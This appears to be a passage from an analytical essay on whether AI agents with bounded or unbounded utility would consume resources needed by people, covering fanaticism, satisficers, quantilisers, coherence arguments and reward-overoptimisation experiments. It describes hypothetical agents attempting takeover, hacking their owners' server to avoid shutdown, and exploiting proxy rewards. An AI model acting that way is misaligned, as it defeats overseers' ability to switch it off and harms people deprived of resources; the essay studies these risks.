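An agent with unbounded utility can also make strange choices when a gamble has only two outcomes. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes someone with $2,000 to give to charity. One charity would certainly save a person from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100 and the same $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria.

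Wilkinson defines "Fanaticism" as the claim that, for any certain gain and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the certain gain.

Fanaticism is another way an agent with an insatiable value can use up its resources. Even if ordinary tokens took too many resources to make, an agent with linear utility might devote everything it had to a one-in-a-trillion chance that the laws of physics allow far more tokens than anyone thinks. It would almost certainly get nothing, and the resources would no longer be available to people who could have used them.

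Cross and colleagues point out that an agent with unbounded utility can keep increasing its expected utility while nearly always ending up in a worthless state. They prove that a ceiling on utility prevents this, because as expected utility approaches the ceiling, the probability of an outcome close to the ceiling approaches 1. For example, if utility lies between 0 and 1 and an agent's expected utility is 0.99, it must have at least a 90% chance of an outcome worth more than 0.9.

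### Wilkinson's defence of long shots

Wilkinson argues that rejecting Fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. He gives little weight to the feeling that long shots are absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000.

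One of Wilkinson's arguments, which he credits to the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead, starts with an option that saves one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. Multiplying that chance by 0.999999 again also seems worthwhile if it vastly increases the number of lives saved, and the same trade can be repeated. After about 13.8 million such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If each option is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. A person whose utility has a ceiling has to refuse one of these trades, because once the prize is close enough to the ceiling, no number of extra lives makes up for a slightly lower chance. Wilkinson admits that some readers may consider this a minor drawback.

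He thinks it is harder to give up what he calls Scale Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, multiplying every value in both by the same positive number shouldn't reverse their order. A bounded utility function violates this principle. Suppose an agent's utility from saving *x* lives is x/(x + 1,000), which rises towards 1. The agent prefers a 90% chance of saving 200 lives to saving 100 for certain, since 0.9 × 0.167 = 0.15 is more than 0.091. But it prefers saving 10,000 for certain to a 90% chance of saving 20,000, although the only change is that both numbers of lives are 100 times larger.

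Some philosophers avoid this problem by ignoring probabilities below some threshold instead of limiting utility. Wilkinson replies that their rankings of options must then change abruptly at some probability. If the threshold is one in a million, they would ignore a chance just below it of saving every future life, but still consider a chance just above it of sparing someone a headache.

He next objects that if the value of an outcome is the total value in the whole history of the world, a bounded utility function can make today's best choice depend on events that nobody can affect, such as how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Suppose the agent above has to choose between saving 1,000 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 3,000. If there are no other lives, it chooses the certain option, which has a utility of 0.5 against an expected 0.375 for the gamble. If a million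 happy lives already count towards the total, it chooses the gamble, because utility is almost linear between 1,000,000 and 1,003,000 lives and the gamble saves more lives on average.

A ceiling on utility always limits the long shots an agent accepts, but the limit can become very weak if the agent counts things that exist anyway. With no background lives, the agent never gives up one certain life for a chance below about 1 in 1,000, however large the prize. It will accept chances as low as about 1 in a million if there are a million background lives.

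In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended the argument from ancient Egypt against objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Cross and colleagues describe Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) as a direct rebuttal of the original defence.

A critic of Wilkinson can argue that the risk worth taking depends on scale, and that what he treats as an inconsistency is a reasonable attitude towards high stakes. Many people would take a 10% risk of losing everything when the stakes are a hundred lives, but not when they are the whole population of a country, and they wouldn't think themselves confused. Wilkinson would answer that the next life saved is worth just as much as the first, which is true but doesn't settle how much risk someone should take with those lives. His defence also relies on intuitions about gambles with very small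 probabilities, and he had warned readers not to trust such intuitions.

A ceiling has another drawback if an AI makes decisions for a population. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) shows that if the value of an outcome is a sum over individuals, bounded theories can favour gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose a coin toss determines whether two people get 10,000 units of welfare each or nothing. In the alternative, the toss determines which of them gets 9,900 units, and the other gets nothing. Each person's expected welfare falls from 5,000 to 4,950, but the total is now certain to be 9,900. An agent whose utility is x/(x + 1,000), where *x* is total welfare, prefers the alternative because its expected utility is 0.91, compared with 0.48 for the original gamble.

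These are objections to ceilings as an account of what is better, but a designer could still put a ceiling on an AI's utility. An AI that reversed a few preferences when the stakes changed might be far less dangerous than one that bet everything on positronium. But the designer would have to consider what the AI would do near the ceiling.

### Making sure of the last token

Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if it has at least 50 sound tokens and 0 otherwise. Each token it makes has a 1% chance of a defect that the agent can't see. If it makes exactly 50, the chance that all of them are sound is about 60.5%. Two spares raise its chance of having enough sound tokens to 98.5%, and five raise it to 99.998%. Sound tokens beyond 50 add no utility, but each spare raises the chance of having 50, so the agent keeps making them. If it could inspect the tokens, it would also have a reason to buy better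 instruments, and then to check those instruments.

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI had even one goal it was never certain it had achieved, it would keep using the universe's resources to gain confidence "in tiny increments". Whether it would do so depends on how much of those resources each increment takes.

Suppose success has utility 1, failure has utility 0, and the agent's chance of failure after spending *r* units of resources is 0.01/*r*. Its expected utility is then 1 − 0.01/*r*. Spending one unit leaves a 1% chance of failure, and spending 100 leaves a 0.01% chance. The marginal gain from spending is 0.01/*r*² per unit, which becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so an agent that loses no utility by spending resources never stops.

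If each unit costs the agent 0.000001 of utility, it maximises

1 − 0.01/r − 0.000001r

The optimiser stops using more resources when the gain from another unit equals the penalty for using it, so 0.01/*r*² = 0.000001 and *r* = 100. The remaining chance of failure and the total penalty are then both 0.0001.

| Price of a unit, in utility | Spending at which the agent stops | Remaining chance of failure |
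|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 10^−12 | 100,000 | 0.00001% |
| 0 | never | keeps falling |

The agent therefore stops because of the penalty on each unit it spends, and the ceiling ensures that the gain from another unit eventually falls below any fixed penalty. With linear utility, the gain might never fall that low. To keep spending small, the penalty also has to be high enough relative to the ceiling. If success is worth 10,000 instead of 1 and the penalty stays the same, the agent spends 10,000 units before it stops.

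A rival use for resources can also limit what the agent spends on a goal. If the agent could gain 0.000001 per unit from something else, it would stop at 100 here too, but it would spend the rest of its budget on the other thing. What people get then depends on which value takes the spare resources. If the other goal is just as bounded and just as uncertain as the first, the agent divides its whole budget equally between them. Rival goals limit the spending on each goal but not the total, so they give the agent no reason to leave resources to people. It has such a reason only if it counts a penalty against every kind of spending.

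### When the ceiling does help

An agent near its utility ceiling has little to gain from a dangerous gamble. Suppose it already has a 99.99% chance of success. Seizing far more resources would make success certain, but if the attempt failed, people would shut the agent down, leaving it with utility 0. The attempt is worth making only if it is more than 99.99% likely to work. By contrast, an agent whose utility is linear in tokens would risk all of its million tokens to win 10^30 at any chance of success above 10^−24.

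This supports Carlsmith's view that an AI's wants may not lead it to attempt a takeover while the attempt could go badly. The protection is weakest when an agent is so powerful that it runs no risk, because even a gain of 0.0001 is then worth taking. It also depends on the agent being nearly satisfied. If the same agent had only a 5% chance of achieving its goal without a takeover, it would attempt one even with a 90% chance of failure.

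### Defending what it has

Besides being uncertain about the present, the agent might lose its tokens later. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to defend one thing until the end of time. It might use matter throughout the universe to build defences in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now.

Such defences could raise the agent's utility by much more than a tiny amount. If a stock of tokens has a one-in-a-million chance of destruction each year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Reducing the yearly risk to one in a billion raises that chance to 99.9%. To have the same chance of lasting a billion years, the stock would need a yearly risk of about one in a trillion. A person who wants 50 paperclips for the office rarely worries about such risks, but an agent that wants them to exist for ever has many to guard against, and human interference is among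 the most immediate.

A deadline removes much of this motive. If the agent's utility depends only on whether 50 tokens exist at noon tomorrow, nothing it does after noon can affect the result, so it has no further use for resources then, even if it is still unsure whether it succeeded. Until noon, however, it has the same reasons to make spares and guard them. A deadline also restrains a capable agent less, since it can do more in a day. Designers can't always use a deadline, because they often want results that last, such as a cured disease or a bridge that stays up.

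### Satisficers

Instead of making the gains small, a designer could build an agent that doesn't pursue them. One such agent is a satisficer, which accepts any option above a set threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe people who look for something good enough rather than the best.

With a threshold of 0.99 in the example above, spending one unit is enough, but spending a billion also passes. Everything above the threshold is equally acceptable to the agent, so its behaviour depends on how it searches. If it considers plans that use few resources first and stops at the first acceptable one, it will probably be modest. If it picks at random from all the plans that pass, and most of them use huge quantities of matter to make success nearly certain, it will probably choose one of those. A designer who makes it prefer the acceptable plan that uses the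 fewest resources has added a penalty on resource use, and again relies on that penalty to count everything that matters. A plan could use few of the agent's resources because the burden falls on other people.

One plan that easily passes is to build a maximiser for the same goal and let it do the work. *Can we just make it lazy?*, another part of the book's online companion, illustrates this with a lazy person who finds an easy way to create a much harder-working mind, which may then do a great deal. It adds that a lazy AI would also not mind removing its own laziness if that took little effort, and concludes that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium."

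The example shows that a satisficer's rule doesn't prevent it from building a maximiser. It doesn't show that the satisficer will build one, because many other plans also meet the threshold, and building a powerful AI that reliably shares its goals might be harder than the original job. A careful satisficer would also account for the risk that the maximiser might take over and pursue something else, which would push that plan back below the threshold. The danger grows if building capable AIs becomes routine, since delegation might then be the first acceptable plan the agent finds. An agent that makes millions of choices also has many opportunities to pick such a plan, and once it does, its own willingness to accept a good-enough outcome hardly matters.

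### Quantilisers

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another design, the quantiliser, which makes extreme plans unlikely without a threshold. It picks at random from the top fraction *q* of plans drawn from a trusted distribution, such as the plans a careful person might suggest. Cross and colleagues think quantilisers could be easier to control or redirect when their values turn out to be wrong, whereas a maximiser might try to get round the correction.

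Suppose the trusted distribution contains 10,000 equally likely plans, which the agent scores from 1 to 10,000. The highest-scoring plan is disastrous because it exploits an error in the scores, and the rest are harmless.

| Agent | Plans it picks from | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10,000 | 0.01% | 5,000.5 |
| 10% quantiliser | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,500.5 |
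| 1% quantiliser | 100 | 1% | 9,950.5 |
| 0.1% quantiliser | 10 | 10% | 9,995.5 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

The 1% quantiliser gets nearly the same average score as the maximiser with a hundredth of the risk. A quantiliser makes any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so the designer only needs to know that disastrous plans are rare, not which plans they are. Quantilising works well against the narrow spikes that Cross and colleagues use in their proofs. If such a spike covers a billionth of the trusted distribution, a 1% quantiliser lands on it with a probability of at most one in ten million, however high the spike.

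The guarantee depends on how rarely the trusted distribution produces disastrous plans. If 50 of the 10,000 plans are disastrous and all of them score highly, the 1% quantiliser picks one of them half the time. Even if only one high-scoring plan is disastrous, an agent that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk, has a 63% chance of picking it at least once. Building a maximiser might also be among the highest-scoring plans, in which case it is up to 100 times as likely to be chosen as under the trusted distribution.

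A quantiliser's safety depends on whether it chooses whole plans or separate steps. A 1% quantiliser that chooses a whole ten-step plan at once is at most 100 times as likely as a careful person to choose any given plan. If it chooses each step separately, each step can become 100 times as likely, and the full sequence can become 10^20 times as likely. The agent could then carry out a disaster that a careful person would almost never have planned, although no single step is far outside the ordinary. Choosing whole plans avoids this, but the agent must then commit to a plan before it knows how the early steps will turn out.

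Quantilisers also miss rare successes. If one plan in 10,000 cures a disease and the others don't, a maximiser that scores the plans correctly always finds it, while the 1% quantiliser finds it 1% of the time. Quantilisers are safer because they stay close to what people would have suggested anyway, so designers who want something nobody has thought of have to choose a smaller *q* and accept more of the risk. The table makes this trade-off look favourable because its scores are evenly spread. A cautious quantiliser loses much more value when nearly all of it lies in the best few plans.

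### Set points

If an agent's utility stops rising at 50 tokens, having a million is no worse than having 50, so the agent makes spares freely. A set-point objective penalises having too many as well as too few. For example, an agent's utility might be −(*x* − 50)², where *x* is the number of tokens, so that having 40 is as bad as having 60, and having a million is far worse. Many systems in animals' bodies work this way, including those that regulate temperature, and researchers have also given language models such tasks.

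This objective stops the agent from hoarding tokens, but not from paying for certainty. For any uncertain amount *x*, the expected utility is

−(average of x − 50)² − variance of x

The variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how widely the amount varies around its average. If the agent has 50 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2, it still loses 4 units of utility. It can reduce this loss to 0.04 by controlling the number ten times more precisely, and to 0.0004 with another tenfold improvement. As with the simple ceiling, the gains shrink but never reach zero. An agent with a set point therefore keeps spending, but on measuring, guarding the tokens and destroying any extras instead of on the spares that an agent with a ceiling would add.

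A target amount also limits only what it measures. People heat a room to about 20 degrees rather than as hot as possible, but they still burn a lot of fuel to keep it there. A designer could add a second target for the energy that the agent uses, so that using more than this amount reduces utility. But the agent then has reason to make sure that it has met the second target too, and to use energy that the measurement leaves out, for instance by having a separate machine do the work. If the designer counts the machine's energy as well, the agent may look for someone else to run the machine.

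A set point has a clear advantage over a ceiling because a plan that turns the Earth into spare tokens no longer scores well merely for including the first 50. The agent also has a reason not to build a token maximiser, which would ruin the agent's score, but it has no such reason to avoid building a more powerful machine with the same set point.

### Whether laziness would last

Making an AI lazy, so that it counts its own effort against a plan, may not supply the penalty on resource use that a ceiling needs. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that a smarter agent can do much more with the same effort. They ask whether they could get someone who claims to have no great ambitions to consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie would grant the wish and list its side effects. Someone who wouldn't spend years fighting malaria might well make the wish.

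The same effect appears in the example with the failure chance of 0.01/*r*. Suppose each unit of effort lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 and obtains one unit of resources. The agent then stops at *r* = 1. If it becomes 10,000 times as capable but stays just as lazy, a unit of effort obtains 10,000 units of resources, so obtaining each one lowers its utility by only 0.000001. It now takes 100 units with a hundredth of the effort it made before, so its laziness no longer stops it from taking the extra resources.

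If laziness means disliking effort, that part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument follows from arithmetic. An AI that instead disliked using resources or changing the world would not become less restrained in this way as it grew more capable. They need a further argument against that kind of AI, and that argument is mostly predictions.

They expect that training could produce a language model that talks like a lazy person, does little work and even refuses some invitations to build a hard-working servant. They predict that this laziness, even if it was real and not just a role, wouldn't last in an AI capable enough to develop miracle cures. They imagine a large international project that penalises an AI in training whenever it does more than a task requires. They guess that companies wouldn't do this themselves, because persistent agents are more profitable. They predict that even the international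 project would achieve only a "surface patch", and they doubt it would survive as the AI reflected on itself, modified itself and built other AIs.

Their main reason is that unlimited pushing, they claim, is a simpler structure for planning than pushing only a little, which they call a recurring lesson of the research so far. The remedies above give this claim some support. Each needs an extra rule about spares, helpers, separate steps or uncounted energy, and a planning agent has reasons to look for whatever the rule leaves out.

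But training might still produce a design that needs more rules. People follow complicated limits on what they will do for their jobs or their friends, and most don't try to remove those limits when they get the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people have never been able to redesign their own minds, so nobody knows which of their limits would survive it. That uncertainty also makes it hard to be confident that an AI's limits would fail. A capable system that kept its limits while it modified itself and built successors would be strong evidence against their prediction, but people would have to build the system before they could find out whether it would keep them.

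## Whether capable agents must be maximisers

Every agent discussed so far either maximises its utility or was deliberately designed not to. Developers don't have to build either kind, and nobody writes a utility function for a language model. The usual reason for expecting capable AIs to become maximisers anyway is the coherence argument.

It builds on the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which applies to an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

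- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

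According to the coherence argument, an agent that breaks one of these axioms can end up worse off by its own standards, through choices that each looked acceptable. A capable agent would notice such losses and avoid them, or its makers would train them away. Capable agents will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if they were maximising expected utility. Omohundro relied on this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives*.

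### A money pump

The standard illustration is an agent with circular preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of its budget to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 1,000 units.

| Trade | What the agent holds afterwards | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 1,000 |
| Gives A and 1 unit for C | C | 999 |
| Gives C and 1 unit for B | B | 998 |
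| Gives B and 1 unit for A | A | 997 |

The agent now has A again but is three units poorer. After 333 rounds, it still has A and only one unit is left. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the agent dropped its preference for C over A, it would refuse the first trade and keep its money.

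Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more everyday example. An AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and gets less than the original $5 membership offered.

### Every behaviour fits some utility function

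The circular trades are a loss only if the agent cares about what it has at the end. Grace was answering the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot lies on the ground and twitches. A utility function could assign 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. The robot maximises that function perfectly. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because she wanted the trip.

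A twitching robot is harmless, so a property it shares with every possible agent can't be what makes an AI dangerous. The argument works better if utility depends only on the final state of the world, because the circular trades then gain the agent nothing. But none of the four axioms includes this assumption about what the agent wants.

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but replies that it can still make some behaviour more likely, which is what matters for predicting AI. She also distinguishes behaviour that an observer could call coherent from behaviour that fits the agent's own preferences. In her example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they agree. Likewise, a robot that twitches because its preferences conflict has a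 reason to change, even though the twitching maximises some utility function.

Grace suspects that such changes usually leave an agent close to where it started but less wasteful. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire. An agent that no longer works against itself also gets more done, as a company does when it stops replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses every policy. Grace concludes that coherence pushes agents at least weakly towards pursuing goals. She doesn't claim to know how strongly, and notes that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of this pressure.

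Her reply is convincing against the idea that coherence has no bearing on behaviour, but it gives much less support to the saturation argument. If becoming coherent leaves an agent's aims close to what they were, a limited aim should stay limited. Suppose an agent wants 40 tokens on some days and 60 on others, and keeps making and scrapping the difference. It could stop the waste by settling on 50, and removing the inconsistency would not make it want a million.

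### Coherent agents with limits

A coherent agent's preferences may cover very little of the world. A chess engine plays far better than any person, but it only compares legal moves by how likely each is to win, so stealing computing power is not one of its options. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to rob banks because he imagined it choosing among all the actions available in the world.

However, training can reinforce behaviour that has effects outside that boundary. Suppose a chess program learns how widely to search, and a very wide search fills the computer's memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs to free memory. The chess program now has more memory and plays better, so training reinforces the wide search, even though the chess program does not represent the other programs at all.

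Coherence also allows side constraints, which are rules that an agent follows whatever it could gain by breaking them. Suppose one trading agent cares only about profit. A second agent gets utility 1 for making the same trade as the profit maximiser when that trade is legal, and for not trading when it is illegal. It gets 0 for anything else. If the profit maximiser would break the law on 5 of 250 trading days, the second agent can copy it on the other 245 and not trade on those five. The second agent is an expected utility maximiser in the theorem's sense, and nobody can money-pump it, but it never makes an illegal trade.

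An agent that values lawful decisions may still break the law, depending on how those decisions are scored. Suppose it gets a point for each lawful decision and wants as many points as possible over its lifetime. Its owners plan to switch it off after one more decision. If it hacks their server to prevent this, it loses one point but can go on to make a million lawful decisions, so it hacks the server. Adding up points over a lifetime has turned a rule about conduct into a goal about the future. If the first breach reduced all later points to zero, the agent would gain nothing by hacking, though it would still have a reason to stay switched on by lawful means. An agent that scores only its present decision has no such reason.

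An agent that cares only about what it is doing now also has less use for spare resources, because it usually knows what it is doing. It may still doubt whether a trade is legal, but even vast resources would hardly help to resolve that doubt. An agent that wants 50 sound tokens, by contrast, can always use more resources to become a little surer that it has them.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

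The coherence argument itself also has a gap. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about sure losses, so someone has to show separately that breaking each of its axioms exposes an agent to one. This is hardest to show for completeness.

Suppose an AI that plans a city has no preference between a wood and a library on the same site. If it were indifferent, adding any small bonus to the wood, such as one extra unit of budget, would make it choose the wood. But it may still have no preference, because the two options are so different that one unit doesn't settle the choice. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the wood and the library equal utility, and the wood plus one unit would then rank higher.

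Someone might try to pump this agent with two trades. It starts with the wood and swaps it for the library, since it has no preference against doing so. It then swaps the library for the wood minus one unit, for the same reason. The agent has lost a unit and gained nothing.

Unlike the agent with circular preferences, though, it had no reason to make either trade. It can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the wood for the library, it refuses to trade the library for the wood minus one unit. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, provided that its preferences aren't circular and it can foresee the offers. An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without a utility function. The usual money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't rule this out.

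Defenders of the coherence argument can prove a version of it by assuming that an agent has a definite price for every swap and that nobody can money-pump it. Its preferences then can't be circular, but the first assumption already implies that the agent has ranked all its options. A better reply is that the protective policy requires memory. A copy of the agent without a record of what it had turned down could lose a unit in the way described, so designers who run many copies would have some reason to give them a complete ranking.

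An agent with gaps in its preferences can still want all the resources it can get, which matters more for the saturation argument. Suppose, as before, that a life takes 50 units of resources and a token takes 0.1. Suppose also that an agent prefers more lives if the number of tokens is the same, and more tokens if the number of lives is the same, but can't compare a gain in one with a loss in the other. With 1,000 units, it has no preference between 20 lives and 10,000 tokens. It might choose either, so its preferences don't settle what happens to people. But if it had more units it would use every one, because it prefers using a unit to leaving it idle.

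### What training selects for

The way developers train agents gives a stronger reason to expect them to care about outcomes. Reinforcement learning scores what a system achieves. A strategy that runs in circles achieves little, so training weakens it. This also answers the objection about twitching, since training would rarely produce a system that valued a particular sequence of pointless movements. The conclusion then rests on facts about training rather than on a theorem.

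Turner argues that reward need not become the system's goal, which limits what we can conclude from training on outcomes. Such training favours systems that bring those outcomes about during training, but many different motives could lead a system to do so. The robot rewarded for binning rubbish, for instance, might have only a habit of binning it and no goal that it would pursue by other means. But Turner's argument does not show that any goals a system does have will have a limit.

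Developers also have some choice over what to score. They can reward an agent for its result at the current step and for an overseer's approval of its action, and leave out rewards the action might bring later. The agent then learns less about setting up future rewards by underhand means. Developers can also train one agent for results alone, then train a second to imitate it except where it breaks a rule. Two training runs might roughly double the cost, a large but not impossible expense. This method fails if the first agent is capable enough to do serious harm before anyone can copy it.

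Companies have commercial reasons to want the second agent, since one that breaks the law or wrecks its owner's data is a poor product. But results are easier to score than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Overseers may also fail to notice when a very capable agent deceives them. A company racing its rivals could settle for the cheaper kind of training, especially if its agents passed the available tests.

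### Whether strict maximising makes a system less capable

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that an AI devoted to one utility function would be too incompetent to threaten anyone. He points out that animals don't calculate a single score for each action. Evolution gave them many separate mechanisms that rule out bad options early, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. These mechanisms often conflict, so each keeps the others from going to extremes. They also direct attention to what is relevant. Without them, an agent would have to consider every possible sequence of events.

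No computer could consider every possible sequence. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000. The real world is harder still. Heylighen imagines a paperclip maximiser that tries to remove every obstacle to its plans. It has to plan for hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. If it replaces wood with metal because of the termites, the metal can rust, and if it then switches to concrete, the concrete may rot.

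This is a good argument against an agent that finds the best of all possible plans, but crowding out doesn't require such an agent. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10^88 sequences, and Heylighen says that rules of thumb avoid the explosion and that more computing power improves play. In the example with lives and tokens, a very simple rule of thumb is enough. Suppose the agent tries one life and one token, then spends the rest of its budget on whichever gave more utility per unit of budget. The life gives 2 and the token gives 10. With a budget of 1,000,000, the agent ends up with one life and 9,999,500 tokens, after a single comparison and no planning. It doesn't have to list every obstacle either, just as a farmer can deal with the most likely pests without planning for meteorites.

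People are the best evidence that crowding out doesn't depend on strict maximising. They have the many conflicting values that Heylighen describes, but they have still taken much of the chimpanzees' habitat.

He also objects that a strict utility function would make an AI less flexible and that the AI would look for loopholes. The loss of flexibility might well make the AI less useful. But exploiting loopholes is one way for an agent to obtain utility from worthless outputs that are easy to produce, so the loophole objection supports the saturation argument's account of what a maximiser would do.

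Heylighen's better argument is that language models get their values from human writing. He says they choose each step of a plan because it is plausible in context, which depends partly on what people find acceptable. A model asked to design a paperclip factory might consider exotic materials, but he puts the chance of its proposing human flesh at zero. That is too confident, because a model picks its words partly at random and training on results can change what it does. More importantly, a plan can crowd people out through steps that all look normal. Buying land, signing contracts for electricity and building another factory are all common in human writing and plausible ways to make more paperclips.

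Heylighen does see a danger in AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies vary, those that spread most will become most common, whether or not they are useful, and they could compete with people for electricity. This selection could produce systems that persistently acquire resources even though they never had a utility function.

### Persistent pursuit without effective limits

The saturation argument therefore works without its first premise, that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A weaker premise is enough, namely that the agent keeps pursuing some aim that more resources would advance and that nothing effectively limits the pursuit. Such an agent may be inconsistent, leave some options unranked and overlook better plans.

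Even a weak tendency can leave people with almost nothing if it continues for long enough and nothing reverses it. If an agent turns 1% of people's remaining land into token factories each year, people have 37% of their land after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. If the agent also cares enough about people to return 1% of the factory land each year, their share settles at half. If it returns only 0.1%, their share settles at about 9%. A conflicting value of the sort Heylighen describes protects people, but how much depends on its strength.

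The limit could also come from a rule the agent follows, from a task that ends, or from people who can switch it off. Whether any of these limits applies to a real system is an empirical question. Experimenters have measured how well language models' choices fit a utility function, but a good fit would not answer that question. A model whose goal was to finish one small job and then stop could fit such a function perfectly, and a model with inconsistent preferences could still keep taking resources.

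## Experiments with trained models

Experimenters have tested parts of the saturation argument on language models, since nobody can give an AI a planet's resources and watch how it uses them. The worst result in these tests is a bad answer or a poor score.

### The proxy score rises while the true score falls

The best-known of these experiments tests the premise that the easiest source of utility is something people don't value. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how a chatbot's answers change as it is optimised more strongly against a learned reward. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used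 most of those labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers that score higher on the proxy. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

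Simple formulas fitted the gold score well. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score is

d(α − βd) for best-of-*n* sampling, and d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes when the proxy picks from about 1,400 answers, and the whole gain disappears when it picks from about 200 billion. Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

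Gao and colleagues suggest viewing divergence as a resource that the optimiser uses up. Using more of it improves real quality until the peak. After that, the optimiser picks up more of the proxy's errors and quality falls, which is a small-scale case of crowding out. But the optimiser here is a search or training procedure, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained model wants a high score, and another reward model stands in for the people who would lose out.

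A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. So in this set-up a more capable model didn't exploit a given proxy any faster, which is mildly reassuring. Larger proxies also led to better gold scores. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and his colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

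The fall in the gold score also rules out the simplest kind of proxy error, which is normally distributed, as variable as true quality and independent of it. With such errors, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true quality on average, so quality would never fall. The fall would fit Kwa and colleagues' explanation, that errors depend on quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length. Correcting for length changed the results but did not solve the problem, and may have made it worse.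 A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), describes a proof that the rise and fall is often inevitable when a system optimises a proxy while answering, and an algorithm that estimates where to stop.

### How much more preference data helps

If the proxy is inaccurate, developers could collect more human judgements and train a better one. Gao and his colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't find a simple rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence the developers allow.

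The argument makes the simplifying assumption that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. A chatbot can do no better than pick the best of these, which is on average less than about σ√(2·ln 2M) above the mean. A divergence of K also limits the gain to σ√(2K), however much data there is, and the lower of the two limits applies.

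The limit on the gain grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the most favourable case, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Doubling the 3.8 limit would take about a trillion comparisons.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxies, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. But a plain logarithm explained 99.0% and fitted very slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the data support very slow growth more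 firmly than they support the exact formula.

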